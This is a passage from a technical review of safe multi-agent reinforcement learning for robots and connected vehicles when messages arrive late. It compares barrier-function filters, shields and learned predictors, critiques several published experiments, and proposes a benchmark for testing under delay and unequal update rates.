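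The quadratic program must also have a solution at every step, which becomes harder as the ball grows. The edge of the ball moves outwards at $u_{\max}\tau$. In Book and Bradley's simulations, the robots have a top speed of 2 metres per second and a maximum acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, so the edge moves faster than any robot once a message is 1.3 seconds old. After 5 seconds, the longest permitted gap between messages, the radius is almost 19 metres. A limit on message age is therefore necessary for the guarantee but not sufficient, as nearby robots need fresh messages well before the limit.

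### Sending messages when a neighbour needs them

A robot knows what it last told each neighbour, so it can work out how large the neighbour's ball around it has become. Book and Bradley use this to decide when to send. Robot $i$ calculates an uncertainty risk,

$$\rho_u = \frac{r(\tau_{ij})}{r(\tau_{ij}) + d_{ij}},$$

where $\tau_{ij}$ is the time since its last message to $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the estimated distance between them. It also calculates a kinematic risk $\rho_k$, which rises when the robots are close, moving towards each other or accelerating towards each other. It sends a message when the combined risk $1 - (1-\rho_k)(1-\rho_u)$ reaches 0.4, or after 5 seconds in any case.

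With the simulation's settings, a robot waits 1.8 seconds before messaging a neighbour 5 metres away and 0.8 seconds before messaging one 2 metres away, if they are neither approaching nor accelerating towards each other. At 1 metre, it sends a message at every step. The rule assumes that every message arrives. If one is lost, the sender treats the neighbour's ball as having shrunk when it is still growing, and waits too long before sending again.

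The simulations compared this rule with four others, using 100 trials for each team size. The table shows the average number of messages per trial.

| Pursuers and targets | Every step | 5 per second | 1 per second | When own state changes | By risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 8,536 | 3,184 | 818 | 1,356 | 260 |
| 12 and 6 | 16,676 | 6,307 | 1,633 | 2,830 | 605 |
| 16 and 4 | 26,455 | 10,202 | 2,597 | 4,796 | 1,011 |

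Risk-based sending used 77.5% fewer messages than the two periodic rules and the state-change rule taken together. It took about as long to catch the targets, and no pursuers collided.

This is good evidence for the saving in messages but weaker evidence for safety, because no pursuers collided under the other four rules either. Pursuers that did not communicate had 10, 80 and 100 collisions in the three settings, but they also had no filter, so the comparison does not show how many collisions the messages prevented. The simulated network did not lose or delay any messages. Book and Bradley do not report how often the quadratic program had no solution.

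### Learning to predict instead

A ball has to cover everything a neighbour could do, although most neighbours behave predictably. Ballotta and Talak instead train a neural network to estimate where each neighbour is now. Every message contains the sender's state, its previous action and the time. The receiver compares the state and action with its own at that time, and feeds the differences and the ages of the messages to the network. A second network uses the predicted positions to correct the action of a simple controller that steers straight for the goal. A third network, the learned barrier function, helps to train the second but is not used in operation.

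Training the predictor, controller and barrier function networks together failed because each had to adapt to the others while they were still changing. For robots that set their velocity directly, Ballotta and Talak instead alternated between ten updates of the predictor and ten of the controller and barrier function. For robots that steer like cars, they first trained the controller without message delays, then trained the predictor.

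The training used 10 simulated robots in a small square area. Message delays were random, with an average proportional to the number of robots within range. At a typical setting, a robot with four neighbours had an average delay of two steps, or 0.06 seconds. Ballotta and Talak measured safety as the share of 100 test runs without any collision. With instant messages, the velocity-controlled robots never collided, even with 20 robots in the same area, and the car-like robots avoided collisions in over 80% of runs.

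Delays made the controller trained on instant messages much less safe, and adding the predictor improved safety considerably. Ballotta and Talak show the safety rates in a graph, without exact figures. Safety fell again when they added more robots at the longer delay settings, partly because more neighbours meant longer delays than the predictor had seen in training. The corrections also rarely fell to zero, so robots tended to settle slightly away from their goals. A rule that switched off unnecessary corrections solved this but led to more collisions.

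These results do not guarantee safety in the worst case, because training makes the predictor accurate on average but does not limit its error, and one badly wrong estimate at close range can cause a crash. Ballotta and Talak also did not formally verify the learned barrier function. A proven limit on the predictor's error would provide part of the missing guarantee, because the separation proof works for any prediction whose error is known to stay within the radius of the ball. A predictor that was never wrong by more than 0.5 metres after one second could replace the 1.5-metre ball and let robots pass a metre closer. An error below 0.5 metres in 99% of tests would not be enough, because the proof needs the limit to hold every time.

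The two methods also handle missing messages in opposite ways. Book and Bradley's ball keeps growing, so the robot keeps further away from a neighbour it has not heard from. Ballotta and Talak's robots discard messages older than 5 or 10 steps (0.15 or 0.3 seconds) and then ignore the sender until they hear from it again. This limits the memory they need, but the controller stops accounting for a neighbour whose radio fails, even though that neighbour is still on the road.

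### When the filter finds no safe action

A function qualifies as a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one action that meets the condition. The functions designers use often fail this test because real vehicles have limited brakes. Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary one at 14 metres per second, and its filter lets the margin shrink by up to 20% at each step of 0.1 seconds. The vehicle covers 1.4 metres per step, so it can keep its full speed until the margin is 7 metres. With brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second squared, it needs 16.3 metres to stop. One step later the margin is 5.6 metres and the filter permits only 11.2 metres per second, but the brakes can reduce the speed by just 0.6 metres per second in a step, so no available action meets the condition. The crash became unavoidable when the margin fell below 16.3 metres, before the filter required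 any braking.

When a filter's program has no solution, the filter can relax the safety condition and penalise the violation. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) does this for robots that control their acceleration. The relaxed program always has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe. A filter can also trigger an emergency stop, but the vehicle may hit something while braking, stop in another vehicle's path, or leave its lane if it brakes in the middle of a turn.

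Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, solve the problem by checking the emergency stop in advance. Their filter has *recursive feasibility*, which means that if it can find a safe action now, it can find one at every later step. The filter uses a *backup policy*, in which every vehicle brakes as hard as it can while steering along its own route. For each state $x$, it simulates this manoeuvre until all the vehicles have stopped and records the smallest margin along the way:

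$$B(x) = \min_{t \ge 1}\, h\bigl(x_t^{\text{backup}}\bigr).$$

It accepts an action only if the next state satisfies $B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k)$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.

If $B(x_k) \ge 0$, a safe action always exists because the vehicle can take the first step of the backup manoeuvre. After that step, the rest of the manoeuvre is still available and its smallest margin is no lower than before. The vehicle can therefore always stop safely, and the filter must start braking early enough to keep this true. In the example above, it would start braking before the margin fell to 16.3 metres.

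Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on maps of a real roundabout and a real junction. They took ten policies that drove fast and crashed often, and ran each filter 60 times without further training. A filter loses its guarantee if the backup manoeuvre would break a margin at any point in the run.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to backup per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
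|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| One-step condition | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Backup with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Full backup whenever an action fails | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| New filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

The one-step filter in the table had collisions even though it measures distances between vehicles exactly, while a version of the new filter with approximate vehicle shapes had none. This is strong evidence that looking ahead to a complete stop prevented the collisions. Every collision with a one-step filter followed a step at which its optimization problem had no solution.

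Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step, and the vehicles do not need to exchange their intended actions. Both members of a pair use the broadcasts to calculate how much of the margin they can use and how to divide it. The proof requires reliable messages without delay, because both vehicles have to reach the same answer. Suppose A and B can safely use 2 metres of margin between them, split equally. If A works from an old message and calculates 4 metres, it takes 2 metres while B takes 1, so together they use 3 metres. To tolerate delay, the filter would have to keep a safe stop available for every position that the other vehicle could have reached since its last message.

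Delay would also reduce the filter's main practical benefit, which is shorter travel times. In a simulation based on recorded roundabout traffic, with 1,264 vehicles, the filtered policies cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds without a collision. They saved most of this time by entering gaps that human drivers did not take. The policies were more likely than not to enter ahead of a vehicle if it was at least 1.39 seconds away, whereas the threshold for human drivers was 3.89 seconds. If a message were half a second old, more than a third of the 1.39-second gap would already have passed.

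### Shields and what they need to know

A *shield* does the same job as a barrier filter for problems with a limited number of states and actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) builds a shield from a safety rule written in formal logic and a rough model of the environment. It treats safety as a game in which the environment moves first and the shield responds. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the shield can always avoid a violation. During learning, the shield blocks any joint action that would leave this set and replaces it with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. For example, if one agent wants to move into a cell where another is staying, the shield can make both stay where they are.

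A *centralised* shield needs every agent's state and proposed action at each step, and must return its corrections before any agent moves. The computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build such a shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. They therefore also developed *factored* shields, each covering one area, such as a three-by-three block of cells. An agent communicates only with the shield for its area, except at a border, where it asks one shield for permission to leave and the next for permission to join. If either request is denied, the agent stays put, which is the default safe action.

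Both kinds of shield prevented all collisions in the experiments. In two navigation tasks with four agents, a standard learning method without shields had about 207 collisions in one task and about 14,419 in the other over 20,000 training episodes. It had none with factored shields. Agents sometimes took longer to reach their goals with factored shields, partly because they had to wait to change areas.

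ElSayed-Aly and colleagues assume that shields have access to the current state. If observations arrive late in a deterministic environment, a centralised shield could still work out the current state from the last observation and the actions it has approved since. If outcomes are random, it has to approve only actions that are safe in every state the agents might now be in. Late replies from the shield are less dangerous on a grid, where an agent can stay put until one arrives and lose only some time, than on a road, where a car travelling at 14 metres per second cannot stop instantly.

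### Filters that need no messages after training

An agent can avoid message delay if it relies only on its own sensors. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) propose DGPPO in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*. The method learns a barrier function and a policy from what each agent can observe within a fixed radius. The barrier function estimates the worst future safety violation from a given state under the current policy. For any fixed policy, the exact value of this quantity satisfies the barrier condition, so the method needs neither a hand-designed barrier function nor a model of the environment's dynamics. Training reduces violations of this condition at states where the policy breaks it and improves performance at other states.

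DGPPO kept close to 100% of agents safe with the same settings in every simulated environment, while other methods were either less safe or performed worse. In one transport task, replacing the learned barrier with a simple distance-based one lowered the safety rate by about 15%. The guarantee holds only if the learned function meets the barrier condition at every state, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard in practice. Local sensing would not be enough at the junction from the earlier examples, where buildings hide the vehicles from each other.

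Gadipudi and colleagues use a filter during training and remove it afterwards. This central filter needs every agent's state and proposed action, so late messages could still cause collisions if training took place on real robots over a network. The finished policy uses local sensing and no messages. It takes 0.6 milliseconds of computing time per agent, compared with 16.9 for the central filter with 20 agents.

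A standard learner trained with the filter collided in 98% of episodes when run without it, because the filter had corrected its unsafe proposals and hidden their consequences. Gadipudi and colleagues' policy therefore learns only from the actions that the robots carried out. Through *distillation*, it also learns to copy the filter's outputs in artificial situations where robots are about to collide, which the filter had kept out of the training data. When the team grew from the three robots used in training to 16, policies collided in 7% of episodes with distillation and in every episode without it.

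For robots that set their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small copying errors do not build up. Let $\nu$ be the amount by which the policy's action breaks the barrier condition, and let $\alpha(h) = \alpha h$ for a constant $\alpha$. If $\nu$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$ and the robots start in the safe set, then

$$h(x_t) \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha} \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

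With $\alpha = 2$ per second and $\bar\nu = 0.1$ metres per second, the robots can cross the edge of the safe set by at most 5 centimetres. If the designers placed that edge 10 centimetres before the point of collision, the robots cannot collide.

No one can check $\nu$ in every state, so a second result uses its average over the training situations. It assumes that the deployed robots visit no region more than $C$ times as often as training sampled it. The probability of a collision at any one step is then at most

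$$\frac{C\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the distance between the edge of the safe set and a collision. If $C = 2$, $\mathbb{E}[\nu^2] = 0.0001$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is 0.5% per step. Over a ten-second run with 20 decisions a second, the total reaches 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. For robots that control their acceleration, the corresponding bound can use up most of the safety margin, and Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests instead.

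The test results were much better than these bounds suggest. Policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three robots. A policy trained with three robots also had no collisions when tested with up to eight, but with twenty, robots collided in 3.3% of episodes with random starting points and goals. In 17 of 18 flights with up to five real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. These flights did not test the drones' own sensors, because a motion-capture system tracked the drones and a ground computer worked out what each one would have sensed and ran its policy.

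## What experiments with delayed communication have measured

Several studies have counted collisions between learning vehicles whose messages arrive late, but these vehicles learned from reward penalties, with no cost limit. Other studies have tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with faulty observations or irregular decision times. No known experiment has measured cost-limit violations under either method when messages arrive late or update rates are unequal.

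### Connected cars in simulation

Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of late messages in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their system, RSR-RSMARL, learns in simulation and then drives model cars without further training. Each car has current readings from its own sensors and older readings from its neighbours. Its policy picks a high-level action, such as keeping its lane, changing lane, braking or making an emergency stop. A controller turns the action into driving commands, and a filter based on control barrier functions corrects commands that would bring the car too close to something. If no safe command exists, the car makes an emergency stop.

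The cars learn with PPO, the single-agent form of MAPPO. An extra network estimates how low an agent's return could fall if its observations were wrong, and training uses this estimate to push the policy towards actions that are less sensitive to such errors. The cars are rewarded for speed and progress and penalised for collisions and for needing the filter. Because there is no cost limit, the results do not show how delay would affect a Lagrange multiplier or MACPO's update.

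Smith and colleagues tested the policies on a highway in CARLA, a driving simulator. The cars used either a simple feedback controller (PID) or model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead. Each row of the table covers 50 test episodes.

| Method | Delay in steps | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, MPC | 1 | 0 | 120.2 |
| | 2 | 2 | 125.2 |
| | 5 | 1 | 161.9 |
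| | Varying, 0 to 5 | 0 | 139.7 |
| Full method, PID | 2 | 2 | 129.5 |
| | Varying, 0 to 5 | 0 | 124.2 |
| Domain randomisation (random noise in training) | 2 | 10 | 95.1 |
| Filter without delay modelling, MPC | 2 | 15 | 75.7 |
| No filter | 2 | 42 | 28.8 |
| No filter or robust training | 2 | 45 | 25.3 |

The collision figures are whole numbers, so they are probably totals, although the paper's caption labels the results as averages. If so, removing the filter made the largest difference, raising collisions from 2 to 42. Modelling the delay also seems to help, since the filtered method without it had 15 collisions, but that method comes from an earlier paper and may differ in other ways. Robust training made little difference without the filter.

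If each collision happened in a separate episode, two equally safe methods would show a gap as large as 2 collisions versus 10 only about 3% of the time. But the gap between 2 collisions and none could easily be luck, because two collisions spread at random over two sets of 50 episodes would fall in the same set about half the time. Zero collisions in 50 episodes is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of nearly 6%. The table gives one figure per method and doesn't show how results varied across training runs.

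The results also do not show how much harm delay does. Collisions do not rise steadily with delay, and the return is highest at the longest fixed delay. Since delay cannot improve the best achievable return, the higher return must come from something else, such as luck in training. The table has no zero-delay row for comparison.

Cars using Smith and colleagues' safety filter collided in three of the six settings of the full method, although the paper describes the filter as giving formal safety guarantees. To allow for late messages, the method widens the filter's safety margin. This shrinks the set of safe states and the set of allowed actions, though the paper says it enlarges the set of safe states. Suppose two cars must stay at least 1 metre apart, and the gap between them may shrink each second by no more than its excess over the required distance. At a gap of 3 metres, they may approach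 each other at up to 2 metres per second. Adding half a metre to the required distance lowers that limit to 1.5 metres per second. In a tight space, a wider margin may leave no safe command. The paper gives no formula linking the extra margin to the age of a message, and no count of emergency stops.

### The same policies on model cars

Smith and colleagues then ran the policies on one-tenth-scale cars with lidar, cameras and Wi-Fi. The cars drove on a three-lane highway and a two-lane oval, with zero, one or two obstacles. The table shows the range of completion times, presumably in seconds, across the three obstacle settings.

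| Method | Collisions with 0, 1 and 2 obstacles | Time, three-lane | Time, oval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, varying delay, MPC | 0, 0, 0 | 33.1–34.5 | 47.5–50.2 |
| Full method, two-step delay, MPC | 0, 0, 0 | 33.6–35.2 | 48.2–51.4 |
| Full method, varying delay, PID | 0, 0, 0 | 34.2–36.1 | 48.1–51.6 |
| Full method, two-step delay, PID | 0, 0, 0 | 34.8–36.8 | 48.9–52.4 |
| Filter without delay modelling, MPC | 0, 1, 2 | 34.5–36.1 | 50.2–53.0 |
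| No communication, PID | 0, 1, 1 | 36.7–39.5 | 54.8–57.1 |
| No filter, PID | 1, 2, 3 | 36.8–38.0 | 51.3–53.1 |
| Domain randomisation | 2, 3, 5 | 36.5–39.2 | 52.0–59.0 |

Vehicles using the full method never collided, and in every setting they drove faster than vehicles using the version without a filter. This contradicts the paper's text, which presents slower driving as a tradeoff for safety.

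These results are encouraging but hard to weigh, because Smith and colleagues do not state how many runs each entry covers. Each method's collision counts are also identical on the two tracks, which would be surprising in independent tests. Domain randomisation had far fewer collisions than the unfiltered method in simulation but more on the real cars, so the simulated ranking did not fully carry over.

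The hardware delay was only 10 to 20 milliseconds, but the cars sent messages five times a second, so a car's information about its neighbours was up to about 220 milliseconds old and averaged about 115. The policies chose an action every 100 milliseconds. If a simulated step also lasts 100 milliseconds, the cars' information was at most about two steps old, well below the five-step delay in simulation. Smith and colleagues expect delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds in full-scale vehicle networks, where information could be up to 400 milliseconds old at the same message rate. All the cars had the same decision and message rates, so the tests did not measure the effects of rates that differ between cars.

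In dense traffic, communication cut the average rate of filter interventions from 18.7% to 11.4%, probably because cars with more information about their neighbours propose fewer unsafe actions. A low intervention rate does not prove safety, because a filter using an old position may allow an action it should have stopped. The experiment also compared communication with no communication, so it does not measure the effect of delay.

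### A junction where vehicles can wait

*SIGN-MAPPO* includes packet loss as well as delay. Its simulated vehicles share a junction with human drivers, and each automated vehicle at the front of its lane chooses between "stop" and "go". The vehicles timestamp their messages and keep the last valid message they received when a new one fails to arrive. Before acting, each vehicle compares its choice with the intentions it has received from others, and may change "go" to "stop".

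In the main test, the collision rate was 0.10%, 97.53% of vehicles completed the crossing, and the average crossing took 35.28 seconds. Delays of 30 to 180 milliseconds and losses of 10% to 50% mainly slowed the vehicles, while safety stayed stable. One likely reason is that a vehicle that has not yet entered the junction can wait safely, whereas a car already changing lanes on a motorway cannot. Safety margins narrowed when human drivers behaved unpredictably in several ways at once. Like RSR-RSMARL, the method penalises collisions in the reward and sets no cost limit.

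### Constrained methods with faulty observations

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests the constrained methods MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, WCMASAC and HASAC-Lagrangian. The last two learn from stored past data. After training, the paper adds small errors to some agents' observations and measures the change in cost. The errors are either random or chosen to cause harm, and their size is capped.

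The table gives the average cost per episode when six agents control a simulated robot hand and three of them receive faulty observations.

| Method | No errors | Random errors | Most harmful errors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lagrangian | 26.9 | 46.9 | 50.1 |

Random errors almost doubled MACPO's cost, nearly matching the effect of the most harmful errors, but left MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost at zero. This shows that a policy can become much less safe when its inputs change slightly. The results come from only one task and varied widely between episodes, so they do not establish that MAPPO-Lagrangian is more robust in general.

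Under the most harmful errors, the reward for all four methods ended slightly or clearly above its level without errors, even as costs rose. An operator who watched only the reward would therefore have missed the problem.

These experiments change the content of observations but not their timing. A late message also causes an error, equal to how much the world has changed since the sender measured it. This error grows with the age of the message, whereas the errors in these experiments stay below a fixed size, and it usually points backwards along the other vehicle's path. Delay can also affect every agent at once, but half of the agents here kept correct observations.

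The paper proves a bound on the harm from any error up to a given size. In theory, this bound also covers any delay whose errors stay within that size, but it is too loose to certify safety. Suppose one agent receives errors of up to 0.01, the two constants in the formula that describe the agents' sensitivity both equal 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The bound then allows the expected cost to exceed its limit by about 590, even if no action can lead directly to an unsafe state. If the cost at each step is 0 or 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100.

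### The missing direct test

As of early December 2026, seven searches of research preprints, covering connected vehicles, voltage control and asynchronous updates, had found no direct test of safe multi-agent reinforcement learning under communication delay and unequal update rates. The searches did not target drone studies or cover the wider web, so a test may exist elsewhere. The closest studies each omit something a direct test would need.

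Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with irregular gaps between decisions. They adapted both methods to continuous time by changing how the critics learn, and compared them with a new method, EPI, on navigation and running tasks with obstacles. EPI had nearly the lowest cost and violation rate in every task. MACPO avoided violations, but its agents were overly cautious and sometimes retreated into corners instead of heading for their targets.

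In these tests, all agents make their decisions at the same irregular moments and no messages arrive late, so no agent is still carrying out an old action while another chooses a new one. Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the gap, but only for EPI, and found that the distance to the target grew with the gap. The effect of the gap on violations remains unknown.

*Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for 5G Routing under Side Constraints* (Racedo, Jaumard and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents, one for each type of service, that plan routes through a shared network. The agents can update at different rates because they learn without waiting for one another. Each plans from a snapshot of the network's load, which may be out of date by the time the plan is ready, so the system checks every plan against the current load before reserving capacity. If a link has 10 megabits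 per second free and two agents each plan to use 6, the system accepts the first plan and refuses the second.

Training took about 30% less time than with a single agent, and the network accepted a similar share of requests. The final check makes old snapshots fairly harmless, but it depends on having a current shared record and on being able to refuse a plan without doing much harm, and two cars that have already entered a junction meet neither condition. The agents also learn from rewards, with no multiplier or constrained update.

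Studies of power grids address constraints and delay separately. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) models voltage control as a constrained Markov game with voltage limits and uses a method based on Lagrange multipliers. *Reinforcement Learning Based Robust Volt/Var Control in Active Distribution Networks* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) addresses delays that are not known exactly and can reach 30 seconds, but it includes voltage errors in the objective instead of setting a cost limit.

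For each of several possible delays, Cheng and colleagues predict a range of grid conditions and choose a command for the worst of three sampled conditions. They then average the commands, weighting each by the probability of its delay. This could be unsafe when the commands differ greatly. For example, if the command is +10 units of reactive power for a short delay and −10 for a long one, equal weights give zero, which may suit neither delay.

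Much of the groundwork for a direct test on road vehicles already exists. *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that trains cars in the CARLA simulator with Lagrange multipliers and a barrier-function filter. The scenarios include one vehicle running a red light and another braking suddenly. The method assumes that shared observations are current. Two of its authors later worked on RSR-RSMARL, whose delay models could be added to it.

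### A test that would fill the gap

Alves Neto calls for open benchmarks that vary delay, jitter (random changes in delay) and packet loss, because most studies build their own environments and are hard to compare. For constrained learning, a benchmark also has to vary the rates at which agents decide and learn. Vehicles A and B at the junction would make a suitable first task, with steps of 0.1 seconds and these settings:

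| Timing | Settings |
|---|---|
| Communication delay | 0, 1, 2 or 5 steps |
| Message interval | 1, 2 or 5 steps |
| Time for which B holds each action | 1 or 5 steps |
| Learning updates by A for each update by B | 1 or 10 |

Changing one timing setting at a time gives eight conditions, including a baseline with no delay and equal update rates. Testing every combination of the lowest and highest settings adds eleven more. With two algorithms and five training seeds, these 19 conditions require 190 training runs, compared with 480 for every combination in the table.

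The lags add up, so a system could be safe under each lag alone but unsafe when they are combined. At the highest settings, B's information can be 0.9 seconds old when B chooses an action, and B then holds that action for another 0.5 seconds. A vehicle moving at 14 metres per second travels nearly 20 metres in those 1.4 seconds.

Experiments also need to compare delay with message interval at the same average data age. With a five-step delay and a message at every step, the newest data an agent has is always five steps old. With no delay and a message every 11 steps, its age ranges from 0 to 10 steps and also averages five. If the second setup causes more collisions, the maximum age of the data matters more than the average.

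Delaying only the vehicles' positions in a simulator does not affect MACPO's learning, because the trainer still has every agent's latest policy. Separate runs should therefore delay the cost reports and the policy information that agents use when they update. The published pseudocode for MAPPO-Lagrangian resets the multipliers at every turn, so the test also needs a version that keeps them between rounds. With that version, the test can check the simple model of late cost reports, which predicts that close to the stability limit, each extra round of delay will lengthen the period of the swings in cost by about four rounds.

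**Mismatched delays.** Each policy trained at one of the four delays should be tested at all four, which gives 16 combinations of training and test delay. Some tests should also use delays longer than any in training, which Gao and colleagues did not try. In their tests, every message eventually arrived. Tests with lost messages and delays that drift during an episode would be harder and more like a real radio channel.

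Agents can exceed the cost limit during training even if their final policy meets it. Shmueli and Shperberg trained their method on a four-legged robot for a million steps. Its average cost rose above the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps, then fell back below it, so a report on the final policy alone would show no violation. The test should record the cost of every policy the agents run, including how often it exceeds the limit and by how much.

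Rare crashes that are hard to see in the overall mean would show up in the average over the worst tenth of episodes. Reward should be reported alongside that average, because vehicles can avoid collisions in the junction by never entering it. Zheng and colleagues use a helpful combined measure, the share of episodes in which the agents reach their goal without any violation.

Experiments should test every condition with and without a safety filter, because the filter can hide an unsafe policy. They should count interventions, emergency stops, and how often the filter finds no safe action. A simulator has the true positions, so it can run a second filter on current information and count the unsafe actions that the delayed filter let through.

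The number of test episodes needed depends on the collision rate the test must rule out. If no collisions occur, 299 episodes are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 are enough for 0.1%. These figures apply to one trained policy under one set of timings. Evaluating the algorithm also requires more training seeds, however many episodes are run, because another training run may produce a less safe policy.
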